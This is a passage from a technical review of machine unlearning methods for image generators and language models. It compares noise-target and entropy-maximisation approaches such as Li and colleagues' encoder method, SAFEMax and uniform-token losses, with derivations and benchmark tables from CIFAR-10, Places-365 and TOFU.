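Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, explicitly reject noise as the replacement output. They work with generators that turn random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Their method computes the average features of the forget class and penalises any output whose features come too close to that average. A KL term keeps the outputs near the original distribution, so pictures that would have shown the forget class show other classes instead of noise. They note that, of the four earlier methods they compare, only Selective Amnesia trains without real images.

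Removing one class from MNIST or CIFAR-10 is now a routine test. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from two types of generator. The generators still produced the forget class at average rates of 0.84 and 0.75 per cent, with FIDs of 7.73 and 3.61 against the retained data. These rates can't be compared directly with Heng and Soh's probabilities, because this method receives examples of the forget class but no labels or prompts.

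### Noise in image completion

A completion model fills in the missing piece of a picture, conditioned on the visible part rather than on a label. Li and colleagues count an image as forgotten when the model can no longer reconstruct it from that part. Their forget set covers 50 kinds of scene for the diffusion model and 100 kinds of object for the other two models.

Like a VAE, these models have an encoder E, which here receives the cropped picture T(x), and a decoder, which draws the full picture. Li and colleagues train a copy of the encoder and leave the decoder alone. With E_old as the original encoder, the loss is

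L = ‖E(T(x_r)) − E_old(T(x_r))‖ + α · ‖E(T(x_f)) − E_old(T(n))‖

where x_r is a retained picture, x_f a forget-class picture and n a picture of Gaussian noise. One training step works like this:

1. Take equal numbers of retained pictures, forget-class pictures and noise pictures, and crop them all.
2. Pass the retained and noise pictures through the original encoder to get the targets.
3. Pass the retained and forget-class pictures through the new encoder.
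4. Adjust the new encoder so that retained pictures keep their old encodings and forget-class pictures get the encodings of noise.

The decoder then receives the encoding of a cropped noise picture and completes it as it always would, with more noise.

The method's theory requires noise with the same covariance as the training images. For 256×256 colour images, the covariance matrix would take about 144 GB of memory. Li and colleagues therefore used independent noise in every pixel, after finding that most covariances in small datasets were close to zero. But neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this noise does not have the covariance that the theory requires.

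The loss also does not train the encoder to produce varied outputs. Each noise picture is drawn independently of the photograph it is paired with, so the encoder cannot predict it. The loss is lowest when the encoder gives every forget-class picture the same encoding, the one with the smallest average distance to the encodings of noise. A completion model with no randomness of its own would then fill every gap with the same pattern, which might look like noise but would have zero entropy. A constant output also cannot share information with n, although Li and colleagues present the loss as a way to increase that mutual information.

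In the diffusion version, the encoder receives the visible part of the picture, the partly noised picture and the noise level at each step. To make the target, Li and colleagues replace the partly noised picture with pure Gaussian noise, keep the visible part, and run the original encoder on these inputs. The new encoder learns to produce the same encoding from the partly noised picture.

### Results on large gaps

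For the main test, Li and colleagues removed the central 128×128 pixels of each 256×256 picture, a quarter of its area. The diffusion model was trained on Places-365, a collection of scene pictures. The other two models, a VQ-GAN and a masked autoencoder (MAE), were trained on ImageNet, a collection of object pictures. The VQ-GAN represents a picture as entries from a learned codebook, while the MAE predicts missing patches directly. None of the test pictures had been used to train or edit the models.

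The table gives the FID of the completions against real pictures. For the forget classes, the aim is a high FID, which means the completions no longer resemble real pictures.

| Training | Diffusion, retained | Diffusion, forget | VQ-GAN, retained | VQ-GAN, forget | MAE, retained | MAE, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.2 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 56.7 | 84.1 |
| Maximise the loss | 34.1 | 45.7 | 16.9 | 115.2 | 75.8 | 112.6 |
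| Noise images as the right answer | 14.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 136.5 |
| Retained images as the right answer | 23.1 | 104.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 72.8 | 145.3 |
| Random numbers as the encoding | 15.3 | 30.6 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 | 146.4 |
| Encoding of noise (Li and colleagues) | 13.4 | 107.9 | 15.0 | 83.4 | 59.9 | 153.0 |

On the diffusion model, the encoder method had the best results on both the forget classes and the retained classes. It raised FID from 14.6 to 107.9 on the forget classes and only from 12.2 to 13.4 on the retained ones. Maximising the loss removed less of the forget classes and damaged the retained ones much more. Using retained pictures as the training target raised FID on the forget classes almost as much, to 104.7, but nearly doubled it on the retained ones.

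The poor score for training directly on noise images, 36.9, should be read with some caution. In Li and colleagues' formulation of this baseline for diffusion models, the denoiser receives pure noise and has to predict a separate draw of noise that the input does not contain, so the best it can do is predict zero everywhere. This training also never includes partly noised forget-class pictures, which the denoiser receives during generation. Selective Amnesia's noise term mixes the target noise into the input, so this baseline does not test Selective Amnesia.

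The comparison with the random-number baseline is more informative. This baseline also changes only the encoder, but its target is a list of Gaussian random numbers instead of the encoding of a noise picture. On the diffusion model, it reached an FID of only 30.6 on the forget classes, probably because the decoder has learned to respond to the original encoder's encodings, and arbitrary numbers do not reliably make it draw noise. On the MAE, the two targets performed almost equally.

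The balance between the two parts of the loss matters little once α reaches 0.05. In a smaller test on the VQ-GAN with 500 pictures, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased FID on the forget classes from 101.2 to 169.4, but raising it further to 1 added only 15 points. FID on the retained classes stayed between 90.8 and 94.7. FID runs higher with so few pictures, so these values can't be compared with those in the table. Li and colleagues also tried uniform noise between −1 and 1 on the VQ-GAN and the MAE and found that Gaussian noise generally led to more forgetting. The two kinds of noise again differ in variance, so the test can't separate the effect of the noise's shape from that of its strength.

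### Where the encoder method does not win

Maximising the loss removed more from the VQ-GAN than the encoder method did, with an FID of 115.2 compared with 83.4 on the forget classes. It did only slightly more damage to the retained classes, where FID was 16.9 compared with 15.0. The pattern was the same with a smaller gap of 64×64 pixels, where FID was 39.9 compared with 22.0 on the forget classes and 9.2 compared with 8.6 on the retained classes. Maximising the loss has no stable end point, but the run lasted only five passes over the data and included pictures from the retained classes, which may have limited the damage.

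This exception did not appear in *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which later tested the same types of model with a 50 per cent centre crop. In its VQ-GAN experiment, maximising the loss barely affected the forget classes, where FID moved from 21.8 to 23.5, but damaged the retained classes, where FID rose from 18.2 to 43.9. With the paper's version of Li and colleagues' method, FID was 103.2 on the forget classes and 37.9 on the retained classes. The effect of loss maximisation apparently depends heavily on the set-up, which is a reason to prefer a fixed target.

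Feng and colleagues keep the noise target but treat removal as a constraint. The developer sets a limit ε on the distance between the model's output for a forget-class picture and the original model's completion of a noise picture. Training then minimises damage to the retained classes within that limit. At the strictest setting, their VQ-GAN had an FID of 139.2 on the forget classes and 26.4 on the retained ones. At the loosest setting, they were 109.3 and 20.3.

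### What an untouched decoder implies

Li and colleagues change only the encoder, so putting the original encoder back restores the original model exactly, without any training. Someone who has only the edited model cannot do this, but their decoder still has every weight it used to generate the forget classes. They could try to train a new encoder for it or search for encodings that produce images of those classes.

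The new encoder must also still recognise the forget classes from the visible part of a picture, because it produces noise for them and treats everything else normally. Li and colleagues show an example with two kinds of fish, one in the forget set and one in the retained set. The edited VQ-GAN fills the first with noise and completes the second, which it could not do if its encoder no longer distinguished the two fish.

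Li and colleagues checked whether the noise carries information about the missing picture. They kept only the central square that the edited VQ-GAN had filled in, gave it to the original VQ-GAN, and had that model draw the surroundings. For the forget classes, FID was 156.7, compared with 29.0 when the original model had filled the square. For the retained classes, it was almost the same, at 36.7 and 36.1. The noise therefore gave the original model little information about the missing picture. However, this test covers only the edited model's output and doesn't show what the decoder could draw from a different encoding.

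Freezing the decoder also has a practical benefit. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) applies a similar design to models that outline structures in 3D medical scans. It trains the encoder to produce noise-like features for the patients to be forgotten and freezes the decoder, which draws the outlines. The stated reason for freezing is to keep the decoder from drifting and the whole model from collapsing. Freezing therefore protects the retained data, but it also leaves the decoder's abilities in place.

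Feng and colleagues update the encoder and decoder together, so their method could change what the decoder can draw. But they score only the finished pictures, and a model can produce noise on request even if its decoder is almost as capable as before.

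## Making a diffusion model stop denoising

Selective Amnesia trains the denoiser on images of noise labelled "airplane". Spartalis and colleagues propose SAFEMax ("simple and fast entropy maximization"), which trains on real airplane photographs but changes the denoiser's target output for them. It aims to make the denoiser stop removing noise when given the forget-class label, so that sampling never produces an airplane.

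### The loss and its schedule

For the forget class c_f, training minimises

L_f = E[ψ(t) · ‖ε_T − ε_θ(x_t, c_f, t)‖²], with ψ(t) = exp(−λt/T)

Here ε_T is Gaussian noise, ψ(t) is a weight that depends on the step, and λ sets how fast the weight falls. Training on a forget-class photograph works like this:

1. Pick a random step t and corrupt the photograph to x_t with the usual formula.
2. Give x_t to the denoiser with the label "airplane" and get its noise prediction.
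3. Take the squared difference between the prediction and ε_T, multiply it by ψ(t), and adjust the weights to reduce it.

SAFEMax trains on photographs of the retained classes in the ordinary way. Unlike Selective Amnesia, it therefore needs real photographs of both the retained and forgotten classes, but it doesn't compute Fisher information or penalise weight changes.

With λ = 0, every step has equal weight. Spartalis and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, so the weight falls from 1 for an almost clean picture to 0.61 halfway through the schedule and 0.37 for pure noise.

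### Which noise is the target

The paper describes ε_T as the "cumulative Gaussian noise in the final latent state", meaning the noise in x_T. The method depends on how this noise relates to the noise already in x_t, which the paper does not explain.

In the usual formula, a single noise sample ε produces x_t for every t, including x_T. If ε_T is that same sample, the loss is the ordinary training loss multiplied by a weight, and the model would keep learning to generate airplanes. The method can remove a concept only if ε_T is a separate sample, which the denoiser cannot predict from x_t.

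A program could also add the noise one step at a time and record the total at the end as the target. That total would be partly the noise in x_t and partly noise added later. The correlation between the target and the noise in x_t is σ_t/σ_T, where σ_t = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. On the standard 1,000-step schedule this correlation is 0.38 at step 900 and 0.02 at step 500, so for most steps the target is close to a separate draw.

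Released code would settle the question, but Spartalis and colleagues' web page for SAFEMax links only to the paper and a poster. Their published code is for an earlier method for image classifiers, described in *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025). The experiments do rule out the first possibility, because the edited models stopped generating the forget class. The derivation below assumes a separate draw.

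### What a perfectly trained denoiser generates

Let f be the denoiser's prediction for some x_t. Since ε_T is independent of x_t and has mean zero, the cross term in the squared error averages to zero:

E‖ε_T − f‖² = E‖ε_T‖² + ‖f‖²

The first part is 1 per pixel value, whatever the denoiser does. The second is smallest when f = 0, so the best prediction is zero everywhere. At high noise levels, the original denoiser predicts noise of variance close to 1, which gives an error of about 2 per value. Training can reduce this to 1 at best.

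The schedule ψ(t) does not change this optimum, because it multiplies the error at each step by a positive number and so leaves zero as the best output. It affects the result only because training is short and the network cannot fit every step perfectly.

Now take a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which adds no fresh noise between steps. When the prediction is zero, each step only divides the image by √α_t. Over the whole run these factors multiply to

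x_0 = x_T / √ᾱ_T

On the standard schedule, 1−α_t rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, which makes √ᾱ_T about 0.0064. The sampler therefore returns its starting noise multiplied by about 157.

Only the 0.5 per cent of values that start within 0.0064 of zero stay between −1 and 1 and are not clipped. The rest are clipped, half to the darkest setting and half to the brightest. This happens independently in each of the three colour channels, so nearly every pixel is black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta, all equally often.

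Although high entropy motivates the method, this saturated static has only about 1.1 bits of entropy per value, compared with 6.7 for clipped Gaussian noise of variance 1 and 8 for uniform noise. This is even below the upper estimate of 2.85 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The values grow because the sampler rescales the image at every step as if some noise had been removed, so predicting zero does not leave the image unchanged. If a developer instead followed Selective Amnesia's procedure with Gaussian noise of variance 1 as the training images, the best prediction would be √(1−ᾱ_t)·x_t. A deterministic sampler with small steps would then return the starting noise x_T almost unchanged, giving the Gaussian output that Spartalis and colleagues want.

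The factor of 157 holds only under certain assumptions:

- **The denoiser predicts exactly zero for every input.** Training covers only corrupted photographs. With zero predictions, the sampler's values double within about 70 steps and are 44 times too large halfway through, so the denoiser soon receives inputs unlike any in its training and may respond with something else.
- **The sampler adds no fresh noise.** With fresh noise at every step, the factor rises to roughly 220, and the picture is still saturated static.
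- **The sampler does not clip between steps.** Many samplers estimate the clean image at each step and clip that estimate. In a deterministic sampler this changes little, because a value that has reached the limit stays there.
- **There is no guidance.** With classifier-free guidance and a zero prediction for "airplane", the combined prediction is −w·ε_θ(x_t, blank). The sampler would then add the noise that it should remove.

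If the program used the step-by-step total as its target, the best prediction would be the ordinary one multiplied by σ_t/σ_T. The factor would be about 58 instead of 157, and more than 98 per cent of values would still clip.

### A noise target with a mean of one half

EraseDiff (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024, *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*) also changes the denoiser's target. The target is usually the model's own prediction for another class, but Wu and colleagues also tried uniform noise on CIFAR-10 airplanes. In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) define this noise as a separate draw between 0 and 1 for each value, which removes the ambiguity found in SAFEMax. They also call the loss term biased, because training on it does not lead towards a model that never saw the forget data.

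A uniform draw between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, so 0.5 is now the best prediction for every value. Putting this constant into the deterministic sampler gives

x_0 = (x_T − 0.5·√(1−ᾱ_T)) / √ᾱ_T ≈ 157·(x_T − 0.5)

A value ends up bright only if its starting noise was above 0.5, which happens for 31 per cent of values. The other 69 per cent clip to dark. About a third of the pixels would be pure black and 3 per cent pure white, again assuming a perfect fit, no clipping between steps and no guidance. With a sampler that adds fresh noise, about 76 per cent of values would be dark and 24 per cent bright.

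A target between 0 and 1 therefore makes the static darker, although the method's purpose doesn't require this. A range from −0.5 to 0.5 would have had the same entropy and a mean of zero.

In Wu and colleagues' tests of the uniform target, the classifier entropy stayed near 2.02 nats, equivalent to 7.5 equally likely labels, while SAFEMax scored at most 1.16 nats. But if both methods worked perfectly, the uniform target's darker static would have slightly less entropy per value than SAFEMax's. The two papers used different classifiers, and neither model is likely to have reached its ideal, so the scores do not show which method produces more random pictures.

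### Forgetting on CIFAR-10

Spartalis and colleagues removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a diffusion model and ran the other two methods for comparison. In this experiment SalUn, from Fan and colleagues, trains only half of the weights, so that the model generates another class when given the forget class's label.

| Class removed | SAFEMax, unlearning accuracy (%) | SAFEMax, classifier entropy (nats) | Selective Amnesia, unlearning accuracy (%) | SalUn, unlearning accuracy (%) |
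|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100 | 1.132 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Automobile | 100 | 1.156 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Bird | 0 | 1.156 | 1.8 | 98.8 |
| Cat | 100 | 1.122 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Deer | 100 | 1.128 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Dog | 100 | 1.118 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Frog | 100 | 1.144 | 100 | 100 |
| Horse | 100 | 1.136 | 100 | 100 |
| Ship | 100 | 1.152 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Truck | 100 | 1.124 | 100 | 99.2 |

SAFEMax scored 100 per cent on unlearning accuracy for nine classes. It scored zero for birds because the classifier labels noise as a bird. On the other classes, the three methods' scores are too close to rank them.

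SAFEMax's classifier entropy hardly depends on which class was removed, varying by 0.04 nats across the ten models, compared with 0.16 for Selective Amnesia. Spartalis and colleagues also describe SAFEMax's noise as more consistent from one sample to the next. This fits the derivation, since a denoiser that always predicts zero would produce the same kind of static for any label. The support is weak, though, because any method that reliably produced one kind of noise would give similar scores.

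### Running time

SAFEMax took 5.8 minutes on average to remove a class, compared with 11.8 for SalUn and 174.4 for Selective Amnesia. The Selective Amnesia figure excludes computing the Fisher information, which takes much longer. Peak memory was 9.5 GB for SAFEMax, 23.2 GB for SalUn and 17.3 GB for Selective Amnesia.

SAFEMax ran about thirty times faster than Selective Amnesia, mostly because it used 1,000 iterations rather than 20,000. Each iteration was only about 1.5 times faster, taking about 0.35 seconds compared with 0.52. Spartalis and colleagues kept the 20,000 iterations that Heng and Soh had chosen for Selective Amnesia and did not test how much it forgets after 1,000, so part of the gap may reflect a cautious default.

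The comparison with SalUn is fairer because both methods ran for 1,000 iterations. SalUn took about 0.71 seconds per iteration, twice as long as SAFEMax.

Such ratios also vary between laboratories. When Wu and colleagues removed the airplane class, Selective Amnesia took 140 minutes and SalUn took 28, a ratio of 5, whereas Spartalis and colleagues found a ratio of almost 15. Wu and colleagues' own method, EraseDiff, took 12.7 minutes. The methods rank in the same order in both papers, and the time saved by not computing the Fisher information does not depend on the number of iterations.

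### When sampling settles the class

Spartalis and colleagues justify ψ(t) by arguing that class information is most prominent in the "early diffusion steps". They count from the clean photograph, so "early" means a small t and little noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so it reaches these steps last.

The schedule is meant to stop the model from generating the class, so it should depend on when sampling adds the class to the image. A lightly corrupted photograph shows its class more clearly than a heavily corrupted one, but when the model reaches a lightly corrupted image late in sampling, earlier steps may already have supplied the class information.

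*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) gives numbers for both. Khilar trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs at many noise levels to track the information in corrupted pictures. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test photographs, where guessing would score 10 per cent. It also lists the step of the standard schedule that corresponds to each noise level σ, and SAFEMax's weight at that step. Sampling moves from the bottom row to the top.

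| Noise level σ | Step t | Classifier accuracy (%) | ψ(t) at λ = 1 | ψ(t) at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 85.2 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 73 | 81.8 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 76.0 | 0.87 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 259 | 64.2 | 0.77 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 397 | 48.6 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 528 | 34.4 | 0.59 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

Accuracy is highest at the lowest noise levels, as Spartalis and colleagues assume. But it rises by 42 points as σ falls from 4 to 0.5, and by only 3 points as σ falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Most of the class information is therefore present before the steps with the largest weights begin.

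Khilar also measured directly when an image's class is settled. He generated 320 images with an unconditional CIFAR-10 model, paused each at 12 noise levels, and restarted generation 12 times from every pause with different random noise. A separate classifier then labelled the 46,080 results. He counted the class as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome at that level and at every lower one.

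The choice between vehicle and animal was settled once the noise fell below a median level of 2.4, and the exact class once it fell below 1.1. These levels correspond to roughly steps 430 and 280 on the standard schedule. An older model of the type that SAFEMax edits separated its classes at about 0.8 times the noise level found in the data. With the same delay, these decisions would fall near steps 390 and 235, still well before the end of generation.

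The timing in an unconditional model may not carry over exactly to a model that receives a label. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to SAFEMax's setting because it uses a CIFAR-10 model with labels. The researchers compared the model's conditional and unconditional predictions along the sampling path and used the differences to estimate how quickly uncertainty about the class falls. Most of the fall came in the middle of the process, and almost none in the final stages. Uncertainty between unlike classes, such as deer and car, fell earlier than uncertainty between similar ones.

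The pattern also appears in larger models. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević et al., 2026) found an intermediate window for most ImageNet classes, but its position varied. A tiger shark took shape at higher noise levels than a paintbrush. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "blue walls" to a prompt for a wooden chair affected the image early in generation, while adding a cat affected it later. The best steps for removal may therefore differ between concepts, and a single curve that always peaks at t = 0 cannot reflect those differences.

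The final steps mostly add texture. Premkumar (2025) found in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* that, in models that work directly on pixels, a large share of the information stored in the network goes into fine detail, which reveals little about the class. Together, these studies contradict the reason given for the schedule, but they do not show that SAFEMax fails, because its usual schedule is only mildly uneven. With λ = 1, steps 1 to 280 get 39 per cent of the total weight, compared with 28 per cent if all steps counted equally.

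### What happens with a steeper schedule

Spartalis and colleagues tested the schedule by removing the airplane class with several values of λ. Unlearning accuracy was 100 per cent with λ = 0 and λ = 1, 98.8 per cent with λ = 50, and 83.8 per cent with λ = 100. They report that λ = 1 gave a slightly better FID on the retained classes.

The timing studies would predict this decline. With λ = 50, more than 99 per cent of the weight falls on the last 100 steps of generation, when the model has normally settled on an airplane. The weaker removal suggests that those steps are not the right place to intervene.

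However, a larger λ also weakens the forget loss overall. The average of ψ(t) over all steps falls from 0.63 at λ = 1 to 0.02 at λ = 50 and 0.01 at λ = 100, so forgetting counts for much less relative to the ordinary training on the other classes. Either the weaker forget loss or the choice of steps could have caused the decline. The better FID at λ = 1 could also come from either, since that setting cuts the average weight by 37 per cent. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the average weight fixed and concentrate it on steps 250 to 450.

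The score was still 98.8 per cent at λ = 50, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that the same network handles every step, so learning to predict zero at low noise may also change its predictions at high noise.

The score may also miss airplanes that are still there. If the model samples normally down to step 100 and then predicts zero, the result is a finished airplane covered with noise of standard deviation 0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. Khilar's classifier, which was trained on noisy images, recognises about four in five photographs at a similar noise level. The classifier that Spartalis and colleagues used was not trained this way and labels pure noise as a bird, so it could easily mislabel a noisy airplane.

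With λ = 100, the weight is nearly gone by step 50. Stopping there would leave noise only half as strong, which would fit the lower score of 83.8 per cent. Spartalis and colleagues say that their sample pictures retain more information as λ grows. If this explanation is right, the steep schedules would hide the airplane behind noise without removing it, and an ordinary denoising program might bring it back.

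Experiments on steering a model's class proportions also suggest that no single part of the process is enough. In a toy problem with six classes, Khilar applied a correction only at noise levels above 1 and got 79 per cent of its full effect. Applying it only below that level gave 43 per cent. His attempt to repeat this on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive.

### What remains untested

SAFEMax's published results cover one kind of model and one dataset of 32×32-pixel images, and Spartalis and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They plan to test SAFEMax on other datasets and on Stable Diffusion, and to compare it with newer competing methods.

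Stable Diffusion makes larger pictures than the CIFAR-10 model, and it removes noise from a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. If it predicted zero noise at every step, the starting noise would grow about 15 times on its schedule, compared with 157 times for the CIFAR-10 model, and the decoder would receive codes far outside its normal range. We can't use the argument about clipped pixels to predict what the decoder would produce from those codes. Stable Diffusion also takes text prompts, which can describe an airplane without using the word, while the CIFAR-10 model has only one label for it.

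Spartalis and colleagues ask whether raising uncertainty makes removal harder to reverse, but this is also untested. Their poster lists attacks that restore a removed class as future work.

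## Uniform token predictions in language and image models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some image models work the same way, with a vocabulary of small image pieces. The maximum-entropy prediction gives every token the same probability, 1/K for a vocabulary of K tokens. Because the network outputs all K probabilities, a developer can compute the entropy exactly and raise it directly, without the noise samples that diffusion models need.

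### The loss and its derivation

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) train a model to give every token equal probability on the texts it should forget. They wanted a target that did not depend on a model retrained without those texts, because nobody can predict what such a model would answer. On TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, a model never trained on the forgotten authors still answered questions about them, and GPT-4o judged 74 per cent of its answers to be made up. They chose random guessing as the target because a newly initialised network guesses at random.

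For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = (1/T) · Σ_t KL(P_t‖U)

where P_t is the predicted distribution at position t, given the true tokens before it, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Writing out one term gives the relation between KL divergence and entropy from the introduction:

KL(P_t‖U) = Σ_j P_t(j) · log [P_t(j) / (1/K)] = Σ_j P_t(j) · log P_t(j) + log K = log K − H(P_t)

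The log K appears on its own because the probabilities sum to 1. Averaged over positions, the loss is log K minus the mean entropy. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss stays between 0 and 10.37 nats, and this bound avoids the runaway behaviour of reversed training. Yuan and colleagues apply the loss to the question as well as the answer, because leaving out the question made performance on the retained authors less stable. They also continue ordinary training on the retained data.

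When a model is nearly certain of a token, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects how large the gradient is at the start of training. Suppose a model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest evenly among the other 31,999 tokens. The gradient with respect to the top logit is 0.017 for KL(P‖U) and 0.999 for KL(U‖P), although both losses have the same minimum. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also puts the target distribution first, in language models that fill in masked tokens, and links the choice of order to this kind of gradient saturation.

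### What the uniform target did to language models

Yuan and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 7B that TOFU's creators had trained on all the invented authors, and trained it to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data in five passes. They compared their loss with reversed training and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of reversed training that changes the model less as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows the runs in which all three methods also trained on the retained authors. Utility combines scores for the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Forget efficacy is 1 minus the average of five scores for how well the model retains the forgotten answers.

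| Method | Utility, 1% | Forget efficacy, 1% | Utility, 5% | Forget efficacy, 5% | Utility, 10% | Forget efficacy, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 0.670 | 0.591 | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.559 | 0.935 |
| NPO | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.565 | 0.767 |
| Uniform target | 0.727 | 0.920 | 0.747 | 0.931 | 0.736 | 0.949 |

The uniform target had the best score in every column. It also kept utility high when Yuan and colleagues removed a tenth of the authors at a time, nine times in a row. In a more realistic test, they made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people it had learned about in its original training. With the uniform target, accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz of short factual questions, fell from 51.1 to 48.5 per cent. It fell to 7.4 per cent with reversed training and to zero with NPO.

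The outputs for the forgotten authors were gibberish. When asked about the occupations of one author's parents, the model still gave the true answer after one pass over the data. After two passes it wrote unrelated word fragments in several alphabets, and it still did after five. Gibberish scores well on forget efficacy because it has nothing in common with the true answer.

A second score, forget quality, fluctuated widely during the same run. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with a retrained one, based on how strongly each prefers true answers to false ones. A value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference. Forget quality was 2 × 10⁻¹³ after the first pass, 0.29 after the second, and below 10⁻¹² after each of the last three. Yuan and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the true answers fell below the retrained model's level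 and kept falling. After the second pass, the only one where the test found no clear difference, the edited model was writing gibberish, whereas a retrained model writes fluent but made-up answers.

Later work confirmed that the method can leave a model's performance on other text almost unchanged. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), maximum-entropy training raised the loss on the text to be forgotten from 3.47 to between 11.3 and 12.2, depending on the run. This is equivalent to going from a choice among about 32 equally likely tokens to a choice among 83,000 to 193,000. The loss on the retained text rose by at most about 0.01.

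*BLADE* (2026) objects that the loss keeps adjusting predictions that are already almost uniform, which disturbs the model for no benefit. Its version of the loss is max(0, τ·log K − H(P_t)), with τ between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.9, training on a token stops once the entropy of its prediction reaches 90 per cent of the maximum.

### Flattening the logits directly

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, reach the same target without computing entropy. In their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), the forget loss at each position is the squared gap between the highest logit and the average logit:

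L = (max_k z_k − mean(z))²

PDU's loss is zero only when all logits are equal, which makes the prediction uniform. Its gradient shrinks to zero near that point, and so does the gradient of an entropy loss, although Entesari and colleagues say that only the entropy loss has this problem. If the top token's logit exceeds the others by a small amount δ, the gradient on that logit is about 2δ for PDU's loss and about δ/K for a cross-entropy loss with a uniform target, where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, PDU's gradient is 64,000 times larger, so PDU should bring the prediction closer to uniform in the same number of steps.

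They also prove that the gap limits the highest probability. If the gap is at most δ, then

p_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (K−1) · exp(−δ·K/(K−1)))

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a gap of 1 between the largest and smallest logits keeps every token's probability below 0.01 per cent, and a gap of 5 keeps it below 0.5 per cent. A gap of 10 allows one token to reach 41 per cent.

PDU constrains the model's loss on the retained data to a limit, which the developer sets slightly above the original model's loss on that data. A multiplier λ determines how much the retained data counts in training. λ grows while the loss is above the limit and shrinks, to zero if necessary, while the loss is below it. This avoids training the model to improve on retained data when it already performs well on it.

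On TOFU, with 10 per cent of the data to forget, PDU gave Llama 3.1 8B a forget success of 0.960, compared with 0.739 for NPO and 0.693 for a retrained model. Utility rose from 0.628 to 0.725. A language model judge rated the edited model's fluency at 7.7 out of 10, down from 9.9. Entesari and colleagues attribute the drop to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

The constraint protected retained knowledge less on a collection of BBC news articles, where Llama 2 7B's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five methods compared. The constraint limits the loss on the next token, while the score measures the overlap between generated and correct answers, so the answers can get worse even when the constraint holds.

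### Why suppressing the answer may not raise entropy

Reversed training lowers the probability of the right token, which raises the probability of other tokens. Suppose a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.5, "physician" 0.4, and ten other tokens 0.01 each. If training removes "doctor" and the others keep their proportions, "physician" rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and each of the others to 0.02. Entropy falls from 1.17 to 0.96 nats, so the model is more certain than before, and its most likely token still reveals the answer.

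Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* on the assumption that the proportions stay fixed, which understates the problem. When training lowers log p for the right token, the gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. In the example, the logit for "physician" rises 40 times as much as the logit for each minor candidate, so the synonym becomes even more probable relative to them.

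Their answer, Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU), flattens only the leading candidates, and only where a sensitive passage begins:

1. A language model marks the sensitive parts of each answer, such as a name. On TOFU these make up about a quarter of the tokens.
2. At the first three tokens of each part, training pulls the logits of the original model's 5,000 most likely tokens towards a common value c. The loss is the average of (z_i − c)² over those 5,000.
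3. At ordinary tokens, a KL penalty keeps the predictions close to the original model's.
4. The remaining sensitive tokens play no part in the loss.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that a model that never starts a name will not finish it. But someone who types the first three tokens of a longer name might still get the rest.

The value of c matters as much as the flattening. Zhai and colleagues found a fully uniform target "too strict" and set c to the average of all the model's logits. If the fit were perfect, c would equal the average logit of the tokens outside the top 5,000. Some of those tokens have logits above that average, so they would rank above the answer. PALU is therefore meant to lower the answer's rank as well as make its logit equal to those of the other top tokens.

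Zhai and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the TOFU data from two models. The fluency score comes from a classifier that detects gibberish, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, forget quality | Utility | Fluency | Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.628 | 0.856 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.628 | 0.852 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.627 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.886 |
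| NPO | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.812 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.853 |
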